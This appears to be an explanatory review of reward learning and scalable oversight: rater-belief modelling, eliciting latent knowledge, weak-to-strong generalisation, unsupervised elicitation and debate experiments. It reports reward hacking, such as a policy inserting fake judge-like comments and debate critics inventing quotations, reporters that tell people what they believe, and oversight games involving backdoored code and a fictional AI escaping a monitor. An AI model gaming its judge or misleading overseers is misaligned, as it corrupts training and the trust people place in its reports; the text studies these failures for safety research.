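where $\omega$ runs over the features people care about, $R_\omega$ is how much the rater values a feature, $\lambda_\omega$ is how far it is really present, and $\epsilon_\omega$ is how far the rater believes it is present. Given $\epsilon$ and enough varied judgements, the learner can work out $R$ and apply it to what really happened. But if raters always believe that a finished installation is also a safe one, their scores reveal only the combined value of "finished" and "safe". The learner cannot tell how much they would mind a finished installation that was unsafe.

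Lang and colleagues tried modelling the rater's beliefs in four small simulated cases where standard training had failed, and it produced the best policy in three. They attributed one of those successes to luck, because the answers had not fully determined the reward. The simulations used the rater's exact beliefs, which a developer would not have. Lang and Forré suggest using a large pretrained model to approximate these beliefs, but have not tested this.

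### Telling values from mistakes

The learner might try to infer the rater's mistakes from the answers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone is not enough to do this. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour $\pi$, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors.

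Many pairs of planner and reward fit the same behaviour. A rater who keeps choosing confident false answers over hesitant true ones may value truth and mistake confidence for a sign of it, or may value confidence and recognise it perfectly. In principle, the rater could also hate confidence and always pick the opposite of what they want. Further answers of the same kind fit all three accounts equally well.

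Preferring the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, does not help identify people's values. For every pair $(p, R)$ of a planner and a reward function, there is a pair $(-p, -R)$ with the opposite values and a planner that acts on the reverse of whatever values it is given. This second pair predicts the same behaviour and takes only two extra minus signs to describe. A theory that people want exactly what they choose may also be simpler than the truth, because it leaves out their biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A realistic planner has to include many such details.

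Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People routinely judge one another's mistakes and often agree, so they must share assumptions that go beyond the observed behaviour. A designer could give the learner similar assumptions, for example that people's judgments usually reflect their values better once they know more of the facts. If users withdraw their approval after learning that the assistant stole a reservation, the learner can treat their first answer as a mistake. The theorem shows that a designer must assume something, but a few widely accepted assumptions might be enough.

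Any such assumptions will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study when this matters. Let $f$ be the learner's model of how a person's behaviour depends on the reward, and $g$ the way it really does. With unlimited data, the learner settles on a reward $R_H$ for which

$$f(R_H) = g(R^*),$$

where $R^*$ is the true reward. If $f$ and $g$ differ, $R_H$ can be wrong, and collecting more of the same data will not correct it. As Skalse explains in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, RLHF assumes that labels match the underlying reward except for random noise.

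Some errors in that assumption are harmless. If a rater chooses as though every difference in score were half its real size, the learner infers scores half as large but still ranks the outputs correctly. But if the rater unknowingly gives every confident answer an extra point, the learner does too, and it ranks a confident answer worth 2 above a hesitant one worth 2.5. Skalse and Abate prove a general rule for which errors are harmless. Suppose a learner would rank policies correctly if its model of the rater were right. With a mistaken model, it still ranks them correctly exactly when the mistake is equivalent to changing the reward in a way that keeps the ranking.

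Lang and colleagues prove that when people's answers fully determine the reward, small errors in what a developer assumes people believe cause only small errors in the inferred reward, so the developer does not need a perfect theory of human psychology. However, optimisation can magnify even small errors in a value model, and a policy can easily exploit a bias towards confident answers. Dragan says that uncertainty about the reward helps with accidental correlations, such as a policy learning that people like emojis, but that systematically biased feedback still leads to wrong conclusions.

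### Asking the model what it knows

The assistant that stole the reservation has the information its user lacks, so a developer could try to get the facts from it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, examines why this is hard. Its example is an AI system that protects a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Such a plan might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

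To predict the video correctly, the system must in some sense represent what happens to the diamond. The developer therefore adds a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses the same internal information to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People train it on simple cases where they are sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer truthfully in cases they cannot follow.

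Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* reports what the system's own information implies about the diamond. A *human simulator* reports what a person would believe after watching the video. Their reports agree whenever people can see what happened. When a plan would fool people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

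Suppose training could produce either a reporter that answers truthfully or a human simulator, which predicts what people would answer. If active learning seeks out cases where the two disagree, it makes training more likely to favour the simulator, because those are the cases where people are mistaken and the simulator matches their mistaken answers. Any mistake in the training labels favours the simulator for the same reason. Labelling easy cases carefully removes this advantage, but then both reporters fit the data equally well.

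Christiano, Cotra and Xu consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label what really happened. This would penalise a reporter that simulates an ordinary observer. But a reporter could still pass by simulating an observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would then give wrong answers about tricks no person could understand.

This argument shows that training could produce a human simulator, but not how likely that is. Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for worst cases and reject a method if they can describe one plausible situation in which it fails. They also give a reason for hope. The system already has to understand the situation to predict the video, so translating that understanding into words may be the most natural way to answer. A human simulator could also be harder to learn, because it has to work out what a person would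 infer from the video. In 2021 they hoped for significant progress within a year, but in 2024 Lang and colleagues still described the problem as unsolved.

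## Extending judgements from questions people can answer to ones they cannot

If raters give misleading answers to questions they can't judge, a developer could stop asking them those questions. The developer would then train the value model only on reliable answers and hope that it applies the same standard to harder questions.

The training data alone cannot guarantee this. Suppose two rules, $f$ and $g$, give the same verdict on every question people can judge and different verdicts on some they can't. Any set $D$ of labels on judgeable questions is then equally probable under both rules, so by Bayes' rule

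$$\frac{P(f \mid D)}{P(g \mid D)} = \frac{P(f)}{P(g)}.$$

If two rules give the same answers to every question people can judge, even a million labels on those questions will not change the odds between them. The value model's answers to harder questions therefore depend on which rule was more likely before the network was trained on any labels. For a pretrained language model, that depends on the text it was trained on and on how such networks learn.

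Optimists expect a model trained on questions people can judge to generalize well to ones they cannot. Burns and colleagues argued in 2023 that a model able to write complicated code should already have some internal representation of whether the code does what the user asked. In that case, the labels only need to pick out a concept the model already has.

### Learning from a weaker model

Burns and colleagues tested the idea in the experiments mentioned earlier, where a larger model learns from a smaller one's labels. They used the term *weak-to-strong generalization* for cases where the larger model outperformed the smaller one. Their models were all similar in design to GPT-4, but the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

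On 22 language tasks, including questions of ethics and common sense, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Rewarding GPT-4 for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the labels, raised this to nearly 80%. On chess puzzles, the larger model could recover more than 40% of the gap when its supervisor was close to its own size, but almost none of it with the smallest supervisors. Passing the labels up through two intermediate-sized models helped.

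The results were much worse for value models, which Burns and colleagues trained on the comparisons used for ChatGPT. The larger model usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller. Intermediate models did not help here. Training the larger model further without labels before training it on the weak labels worked best, but still left most of the gap.

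Part of the trouble was that the larger model began to imitate its supervisor's mistakes. When the supervisor was much smaller, this often made the larger model's accuracy fall after an initial rise, before the model had finished its first pass through the training data. Stopping at the best moment would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. With unlimited data, a model that fitted the supervisor's labels perfectly would copy the supervisor exactly and recover none of the gap.

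Larger models copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn that this may not apply to human supervisors. A small model's mistakes may be hard for a large model to imitate, whereas a model trained on human text will probably be good at predicting human mistakes. The pretraining text also contained people's answers to similar tasks, which may have made the right concepts unusually easy to bring out. The experiments measured only the value models' accuracy, so they do not show how reliable the models would be if a policy were optimised against them.

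### Better results that did not always transfer

By 2026, methods had improved greatly on small models. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), two researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor and a 4-billion-parameter model. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days, running their own experiments and sharing results, and reached 97%. Anthropic measured this on a dataset of chat preferences, a task close to the one on which Burns and colleagues had recovered 10%.

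The best method also recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on code. The second best recovered 75% on mathematics but worsened the results on code. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. The AI researchers tended to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they were given. They could also submit each idea to a server that scored it against correct answers, but no such server could exist for questions nobody can judge.

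Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested whether value models trained on weak labels carry over to new data. They trained 8-billion-parameter models on labels from much smaller ones, using three helpfulness and three harmlessness preference datasets, and evaluated each model on all the datasets in its category. One Llama model trained in the standard way recovered 73% of the gap on its own dataset, but beat its weak supervisor by only 0.6 percentage points on another helpfulness dataset.

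On average, models trained in the standard way fell 1.0 point short of the ceiling on the dataset they were trained on and 6.4 points short on the others. The weak labels accounted for only about 1.2 of those 6.4 points, and the other 5.2 remained even when the labels were correct. This is a problem for a plan that relies on getting correct labels for one set of questions and applying them to another.

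Le and colleagues' remedy penalises the value model when its internal representations of responses drift from those of the pretrained model. It reduced the extra loss from weak labels to 0.2 points but did not reduce the 5.2-point loss. Some of that loss may reflect differences in what people wanted rather than a failure to generalise, because the datasets had different raters and instructions.

### Training on easy questions

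Weak-to-strong generalisation uses labels for the hard task, some of them wrong, while *easy-to-hard generalisation* uses good labels for easier tasks and none for the hard one. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* suggests that easy-to-hard generalisation may be especially useful when raters make systematic errors on hard tasks, because those errors are absent from the training data and training doesn't reward the model for copying them. It also fits active learning well, because the developer can restrict the queries to questions that raters judge reliably.

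On ordinary question-answering datasets, pretrained models with up to 70 billion parameters, tuned on easy questions, have often done about as well on hard questions as models tuned on the hard ones. But people knew the answers to those hard questions, which were mostly longer or more specialised versions of the easy ones, such as questions from a higher school grade.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tried to extend judgements between much less similar tasks. They trained a *probe*, a weighted sum of a language model's internal activations, to tell true from false statements about which of two numbers is larger. They then used it to find malicious sequences of computer commands. Given one malicious and one safe sequence, the probe ranked them correctly 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter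 model and 67% with an 8-billion-parameter one. Something like a general representation of truth evidently transferred from one task to the other, at least in the larger model.

Extending judgements to harder questions was less reliable when another feature competed with truth. Canavan and colleagues gave models pairs of solutions to mathematics problems and added a note that a character agreed with one solution, chosen at random. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points, whether or not they used labels for easy problems. Adding exclamation marks or changing the tense of a solution did much less damage, presumably because the models are more sensitive to who agrees with whom.

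### Labels that agree with one another

*Unsupervised elicitation* dispenses with labels from people altogether. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method that searches for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each candidate set $D$ the score

$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all other labelled examples}) - I(D),$$

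where $P$ is the pretrained model's probability for label $y_i$ on example $x_i$, $I(D)$ is the number of logical contradictions and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The search starts from a few random labels, usually eight. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label the model finds most probable in light of the others, and repairs any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally even if it doesn't, to avoid getting stuck.

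A small example in the paper has four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse. Logic requires exactly one claim in each pair to be true, but a labelling that favours lying and cheating would meet that requirement as well as one that favours honesty and correct code. The method favours honesty and correct code because the pretrained model has learned from human text what "harmless" means.

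Fine-tuning on these labels gave 77.0% accuracy at checking mathematics solutions, compared with 78.1% for correct labels, and 90.9% at spotting common misconceptions, compared with 92.0%. On a set of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, the method reached 68.0%, compared with 65.5% for training on labels from people. It also predicted a blogger's gender correctly about 80% of the time, while five human annotators were right 60% of the time, so it can bring out an ability that exceeds theirs.

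Wen and colleagues then trained a value model on 5,000 comparisons labelled this way, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored as well as one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, with higher scores on chat and safety but lower scores on mathematics and code. The scores came from a production value model for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure agreement with the standards that value model had learned. They don't show what the assistant would do where those standards are wrong.

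The method cannot find a preference that nothing in the model's pretraining makes likely. When Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one containing the word "sun", the method did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) proves that such methods succeed when the pretrained model is already a good approximation of the process that generated the data. Nobody can check whether that condition holds for questions beyond human judgement.

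A mutually consistent set of labels can also describe the wrong concept. When Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were factually correct, almost every method gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth. When they mixed mathematics solutions with claims about political values, the methods assigned about as much confidence to their answers on the political claims as on the mathematics. They did not test the fine-tuning version of Wen and colleagues' method, only a related method that takes less computation and produces labels of similar accuracy. Canavan and colleagues warn that on a task with no known answers, such a failure would go unnoticed until it caused harm.

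A model can also have knowledge that people cannot elicit unless they already share it. *Retrospective on my unsupervised elicitation challenge* describes an exercise from an Ancient Greek textbook that Claude Opus 4.6 got wrong by default. The author, who had been learning Greek, could get it to answer correctly and challenged people who knew no Greek to do the same. Nothing worked until the next model, Opus 4.7, answered correctly on the first try. This is only one exercise, but it shows how little a non-expert can do to recognise when a model could give a better answer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, makes the broader point that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it relies less on independent evidence.

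### The Deep Value Benchmark

Political leaning and truth can be competing explanations of the same labels. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests how language models handle this ambiguity when the labels are people's preferences. In its examples, the user always chooses the same combination of a *deep value*, such as avoiding harm, and a *shallow preference*, such as liking formal language, so both explain the choices equally well. The test question then separates the value from the preference.

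The deep values are six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice and keeping faith, and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition and security. GPT-4o proposed pairs of opposites for the shallow preferences, and human raters helped select 20 pairs that applied widely and had no obviously better side. The choices concern AI tools in eight fields, among them law, health care and finance.

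In one set of examples, a user chooses between AI tools for reviewing contracts. The table shows a paraphrased example and how the corresponding test item swaps the shallow features.

| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Example (the user picks A) | Tries to minimise harm to the people involved and adapts to the user, but may not correct past errors | Corrects past errors and sticks to fixed methods, but does not adapt to the user |
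| Test item | Tries to minimise harm to the people involved and sticks to fixed methods | Corrects past errors and adapts to the user |

A model will predict A in the test item if it attributes the user's earlier choices to concern about harm, and B if it attributes them to a liking for adaptable tools.

Ashkinaze and colleagues gave nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta 12,000 test questions each, with 5, 20 or 40 examples in the prompt. The models followed the deep value in 30% of their answers, and every model was below the 50% expected from guessing. The number of examples made almost no difference, as the Bayes calculation predicts for examples that fit both explanations. The rate was highest for tradition, at 51%, and universalism, at 42%.

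Larger models did slightly worse overall. The smaller model followed the deep value more often in three of five pairs from the same family, and the average difference within pairs was 7 percentage points. In a follow-up experiment, Llama 3 followed the deep value 37% of the time with 8 billion parameters and 24% with 70 billion, while the larger of two Gemini models followed it 40% of the time and the smaller 34%. Telling the models to generalise from the deep value raised the average only to 33%. Asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%, apparently because they focused on the surface features in their reasoning.

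People who were told which value a user held predicted the intended choice 91% of the time, so the options do express the values. But this does not show how often people would infer the value from the examples. Predicting B is also a reasonable guess, since the examples support both explanations and many real choices are based on style. The 30% is best read as a measure of which explanation these models favour by default.

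The benchmark is also a limited guide to value models because it put the examples in a prompt instead of training the tested models on them, and because real preferences rarely match a surface feature so perfectly. Those models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

### Are human values simple enough to carry over?

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong as beren, thinks pretrained models make the problem much easier than it once looked. They already represent human values well, as people express them in language, so fine-tuning only has to prioritize those concepts. Millidge also suspects that values are low-dimensional, with perhaps fewer than ten factors explaining most of the variation in how people rate the goodness of different actions.

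Millidge's main evidence is *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on one narrow fault, such as writing bad code, also makes it give false medical advice and praise Hitler. Researchers have often traced this to one or a few directions in the model's internal activations. If a single direction links so many kinds of bad behaviour, training a model to be good in many respects might make it good in others too.

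Having few factors would reduce the number of labels needed. If an output's true reward is a weighted sum of ten known factors, a modest number of comparisons can determine the ten weights, but only if the outputs being compared vary on all ten factors. Suppose one factor is whether a decision can ever be reversed, and every decision that raters can judge is reversible. No number of their labels would then determine the weight on that factor, even though the factor might matter more than the other nine when a system makes decisions that people can't follow.

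A direction that separates good from evil may also be too coarse. In the contract example, both options express something good, and the model has to work out which good the user puts first. Even ten factors that explain 95% of the variation in ordinary cases could miss what matters in unusual ones, and optimisation would push the policy towards outputs that score too highly because of the missing 5%. Millidge accepts that a policy can find outputs that a value model approves and people would reject, and favours tracking uncertainty and acting conservatively. Millidge doesn't claim to have a general answer for truly new situations, and notes that an ancient Egyptian might find today's morality as bad as we find theirs.

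Critics focus most on those situations. The essay *What Values May an AI Learn?* describes a *distributional leap* from training, where an AI system cannot do catastrophic damage, to circumstances in which it could take over the world. Developers can't run a safety test in those circumstances because failure might cause irreversible damage, so they have to predict how the system's values will generalise.

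In the essay's example of honesty, a value model could reward either true answers or answers that the user believes, and the two rules seem about equally simple. As with the human simulator described earlier, raters' mistakes favour the second rule, so according to the essay, training is likely to favour telling users what they already think.

The essay's argument assumes a value model trained from scratch. According to the essay, today's language models instead start by learning from human reasoning, which probably explains much of why they are mostly nice, but it is unclear how long this will last as developers do more reinforcement learning. This is a point of disagreement with Millidge that experiments on current models could help settle.

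Showing that a pretrained model understands human values would not show that training will extend people's judgements correctly to questions they cannot answer. The model also understands users' beliefs, and training has to tie the score to the values instead. In the Deep Value Benchmark, Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models matched options to values with high accuracy when told which values were involved. When the models had to infer the reason for a user's choices, they usually settled on style. Emergent misalignment is evidence that moral lessons can generalise, because fine-tuning on a narrow task changed models' moral behaviour more broadly. But that fine-tuning used plainly bad behaviour, so it doesn't show that training would pick out the right value from several good ones.

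### Questions that separate rival rules

Active learning can help when two rules disagree on a question that people can judge. In the contract example, the learner could ask the user about the test item, which swaps the original pairing. Suppose the learner initially assigns a 30% probability to the user caring about harm and 70% to the user liking adaptable tools, in line with the benchmark's average, and assumes that the user answers according to their real reason 90% of the time. Another example with the original pairing would provide no information, while the swapped pair provides 0.46 bits on average. If the user picks the fixed tool that minimises harm, the odds that they care about harm rise from 3:7 to 27:7, a probability of 79%. A second answer of the same kind raises the probability to 97%.

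An ensemble would never flag this question if all its members had learned adaptability. To guard against that, a developer could train a second value model to fit the same labels but disagree with the first as much as possible on the hard, unlabelled questions. The developer could then search the judgeable questions for any on which the two models also disagree. Yudkowsky's idea of blocking the concept already learned, to see whether another fits the data, would serve the same purpose.

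The honesty example shows where this approach stops working. One rule scores an answer by whether it is true, another by whether the user believes it, and a third by whether the best available judge would accept it after checking.

| Question | True answer | User's belief | Best judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of France, user knows it | Paris | Paris | Paris |
| Capital of Australia, user is mistaken | Canberra | Sydney | Canberra |
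| Safety of a design that misleads every expert | Unsafe | Safe | Safe |

The question about France does not distinguish between the rules. The question about Australia is useful because the user is wrong and a rater with an atlas can tell. If the three rules start with equal probability and the rater is right 95% of the time, two such answers in favour of the truth lower the user-belief rule's probability to about 0.1%. The other two rules end up at almost 50% each, and more questions of this kind will never separate them.

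Only a question like the one about the design could tell the rival rules apart, but the best judge would have to label it and would get it wrong. Asking it would therefore favour the judge's-verdict rule, for the same reason that contested questions favoured "looks good" over "good" earlier. In general, a useful query exists only if the rival rules disagree on some question that people can judge correctly. If they don't, the developer can rely on whatever inclination the pretrained model has, or find a way for people to judge more questions correctly.

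## Helping people judge harder questions

Suppose a town asks an AI system for a 40-page development plan, and the value model has to learn whether such plans serve the town's interests. A resident who spends an evening reading the plan can tell whether it sounds sensible, but probably not whether the town can afford it. The AI developer could train the value model on simpler plans and hope that it applies the same standard to this one, or help the resident judge this one better. Methods for helping people judge better belong to *scalable oversight*, the study of how to supervise systems whose work is too hard or too plentiful for people to check unaided. Three proposals from 2018 each replace one hard judgement with several easier ones.

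### Three ways to break up a judgement

*Recursive reward modelling* gives human raters AI assistants. Developers first collect people's judgements of small tasks, such as summarising a budget, checking a column of figures or listing who would lose from a change in rents. They fit a value model to these judgements and use it to train assistants. A resident then compares two 40-page plans using the assistants' summaries, checks and objections, and a second value model learns from these better-informed comparisons. Developers use the second model to train a system that writes plans, and that system can help people judge something harder, such as a 20-year strategy for the whole region. Anthropic describes the general method as using assistants trained on an imperfect reward to build a better reward, then repeating. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) notes that errors can spread from one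 stage to the next. If the first assistants learned to write reassuring summaries, residents will approve bad plans and the second value model will learn from that approval.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) explains *iterated amplification*, which combines the answers to several simple questions to train a model on a difficult one. For example, a resident splits "Does this plan serve the town?" into ten questions, such as "Can the town repay the loan?" and "Can older people still reach the clinic?" Copies of the current model answer them, the resident combines the answers into a verdict, and developers train the model to give that verdict directly. In the next round, the improved model can answer questions that would previously have had to be split into ten. After three rounds, one verdict reflects the equivalent of 1,000 of the original model's answers, provided that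 training loses nothing. The resident still has to know how to divide the question.

In *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed, one model defends the plan and another attacks it. The attacker might argue that the plan will bankrupt the town. The defender replies that a new bus line will bring in \$2 million a year, the attacker disputes the passenger forecast, and the defender cites a survey. The attacker then points out that the survey took place during a festival. The resident can check that date without understanding the rest of the plan, and the model that wins the dispute gets the reward. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example, in which an argument about a large change to a program narrows to which version of a code library is installed.

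If every claim in the plan rests on ten others, and a resident can check claims three levels down, there are 1,000 claims to check. Amplification needs an answer to each of them, mostly from the model, while in a debate the resident checks only one. But debate works only if the attacker knows which claim is false.

### Whether debate produces better labels

Most early experiments used questions about a story that the debaters could read and the judge could not. In 2022, short debates between people did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. Later studies found that judges did better with debate than with *consultancy*, in which one model argues for an answer unopposed. The advantage weakened when the judge could read the story too, so some of the benefit had come from the debaters' quotations. In 2023, Anthropic tried a single running dialogue instead of a tree of sub-claims. This made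 the process less brittle, but some questions took an extreme amount of work to resolve. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported that training the debaters raised judges' accuracy by 4 percentage points.

A value model needs accurate labels for answers that the judge can see but has trouble checking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate provides them. It used 976 programming-contest problems and 120 logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, because a computer can check the answers to both. A proposer wrote a solution and argued for it over two rounds. A critic, another copy of the same model, chose whether to agree and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The main baseline was consultancy, in which the proposer defended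 its solution without a critic. Models never had to defend answers they would not have chosen, a requirement that had made consultancy look artificially bad in some earlier studies.

Accuracy can be a misleading measure because a judge that approves everything would be 65% accurate whenever 65% of the solutions were correct. Elasky and colleagues instead used macro-F1, which scores the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averages the two. The judge that approves everything would score only 39 out of 100. The table shows how often each model could solve the problems alone, how much higher the judge's macro-F1 was with debate than with consultancy, and how often the judge did its own checking when it reached a correct verdict.

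| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone, debater / judge | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% / 65.2% | 14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% / 59.0% | 1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% / 52.0% | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% / 12.5% | 14.0 | 88% → 91% |
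| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% / 28.8% | 15.7 | 100% → 100% |

Debate helped three of the five pairings and made no significant difference to the other two. With a simpler judge prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points because consultancy worked better. In the pairings that benefited, the share of wrong solutions the judge approved fell by 7 to 10 points, while the share of correct solutions it rejected hardly changed. Reducing wrong approvals is more useful for training than reducing wrong rejections, because approving a wrong solution teaches the policy to repeat it.

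Elasky and colleagues attribute the two failures to two conditions, neither of which held in the pairings that failed. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. The first condition is hard to verify where it matters most, because testing whether a critic beats a judge requires known answers, and nobody has those for the town's plan.

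Almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement. In the pairings that benefited, removing the later speeches left at least 94% of verdicts unchanged. On the programming problems, adding a second independent consultant did not close the gap, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The experiment tested only five pairings, so the two conditions are only a plausible hypothesis. It also didn't train a policy, so it could not show whether debaters would learn to exploit the judge.

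### Training against a debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve mathematics problems, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. In the baseline, the judge saw only the solution. In the debate, the same policy also wrote a critique, and the judge saw both. The judge voted eight times. For example, if six votes favoured the solution, the solver's reward was 0.75 and the critic's was 0.25.

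Without a critic, accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then fell while the reward kept rising. The policy learned to insert comments made to look like the judge's, and by 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations also shrank steadily, from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed close to that. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is only two percentage points, but the stability matters more, because a developer without correct answers could not tell when to stop training without a critic.

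The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues prevented this by limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words, which leaves little room to explain a subtle mistake. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge in training unless developers restrict them. When they deliberately weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and the judge often believed them. Letting the solver reply restored accuracy to nearly the level reached with the normal judge. Rebuttals may therefore matter in training even though they did not improve the labels that Elasky and colleagues measured.

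It is less clear whether the critic needs training. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that critics with fixed weights did no better than no critic. The research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-n sampling as a low-compute substitute for training, and found that adding a critic reduced exploitation of the judge on programming and formal-proof tasks. Choosing the most effective of ten critiques gave no measurable further improvement. But the study used only 28 questions, and choosing the best of ten critiques optimises the critic far less than a long training run would.

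A program can check the answers to all these tasks. Kenton and colleagues warn that telling a persuasive argument from a sound one may be much harder on questions of value. The town's plan may have no single error that a critic could point out, the way it can point out a skipped step in a proof.

### Supervising a much stronger system

In these experiments, the judge was only somewhat weaker than the model it judged. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated what happens as the gap grows. In the paper, language models of different abilities played four games, each between an overseer and an opponent. In Debate, the overseer is the judge. In Mafia, villagers try to identify a hidden killer. In Backdoor Code, an auditor looks for sabotage in a program, and in Wargames, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI from escaping.

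They measured general ability by Elo ratings from a public site where users vote between chatbots. A lead of 400 points means that users should prefer the stronger model about ten times in eleven. From curves fitted to the games, Engels and colleagues estimated how often oversight would succeed across a gap of 400 points:

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
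| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The estimate for Debate is barely better than guessing, since a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. It looks much higher than the estimates for the other games, but a random player almost never wins those.

These figures assume the best number of intermediate steps, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so if each of four steps has an 85% chance of success, the chance that all four succeed is only 52%. Engels and colleagues multiplied the probabilities as if the steps were independent, but they note that real errors could compound or partly cancel.

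In one encouraging debate result, more capable judges performed better on questions about common misconceptions, but more capable debaters were no better at misleading them. In Backdoor Code, however, greater ability helped the attacker more than the auditor. The researchers only prompted the models to deceive, so the results may not hold for a model that has learned to deceive through training.

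### Putting the answers back together

Even if every debate went well, somebody would have to combine the results. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections to relying on these methods for important decisions. The paper is about whether a new AI system is safe to deploy, but its objections also apply to the town.

The first objection is that the subtasks still require judgement. One part of the plan might depend on how much weight to give a survey of 200 residents, and experts could disagree about that as much as about the whole plan. Bowkis and colleagues accept that dividing a question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they consider it an open question how often this is true of the research tasks that concern them.

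The second objection is that existing methods have no good way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated. Suppose the verdict on the plan depends on ten subtasks, each judged with 95% reliability, and is right only if all ten are. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten judgements are right is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60.$$

The chance is 95% if the errors always occur together, for example because every judgement relies on the same population forecast, and 50% if no two errors ever occur together. So if each judgement is 95% reliable, the verdict could be anywhere from 50% to 95% reliable.

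In this case, assuming independence makes the verdict look less reliable than it may be. When the ten judgements are separate checks for the same flaw, assuming independence produces false confidence. Suppose the plan has an even chance of containing a serious flaw, and each of ten reviewers would miss it half the time. If all ten find nothing and their errors are independent, the chance of a flaw falls to 0.1%. If the reviewers share a blind spot, so that either all of them miss the flaw or all of them catch it, the chance is still 33%.

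AI reviewers are especially likely to share blind spots, because copies of one model have the same weights and training data. Bowkis and colleagues add that some correlations are hard to detect, since studies can be dependent as a group even when no two of them are correlated. Basing the verdict on a few key studies would simplify the calculation, but the verdict would then depend on whoever picked them.

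### Newer debate protocols

Some recent work on debate restricts which arguments a debater may use. It began as a response to *obfuscated arguments*, a problem Barnes described in 2020. The plan's defender can break a false claim into so many difficult sub-claims that the attacker knows one must be wrong but can't find it. This problem doesn't arise in the original theory, which assumes that debaters have unlimited computing power.

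Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have the attacker assign a probability to every sub-claim. The defender must then choose one probability to dispute as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that sub-claim. If the defender has hidden a flaw that neither side can locate, the attacker can give low probabilities to many sub-claims, and the defender can't reliably show that any one of them is too low. But a correct argument also loses if small changes in those probabilities would overturn it. In 2026 they corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of a stable argument.

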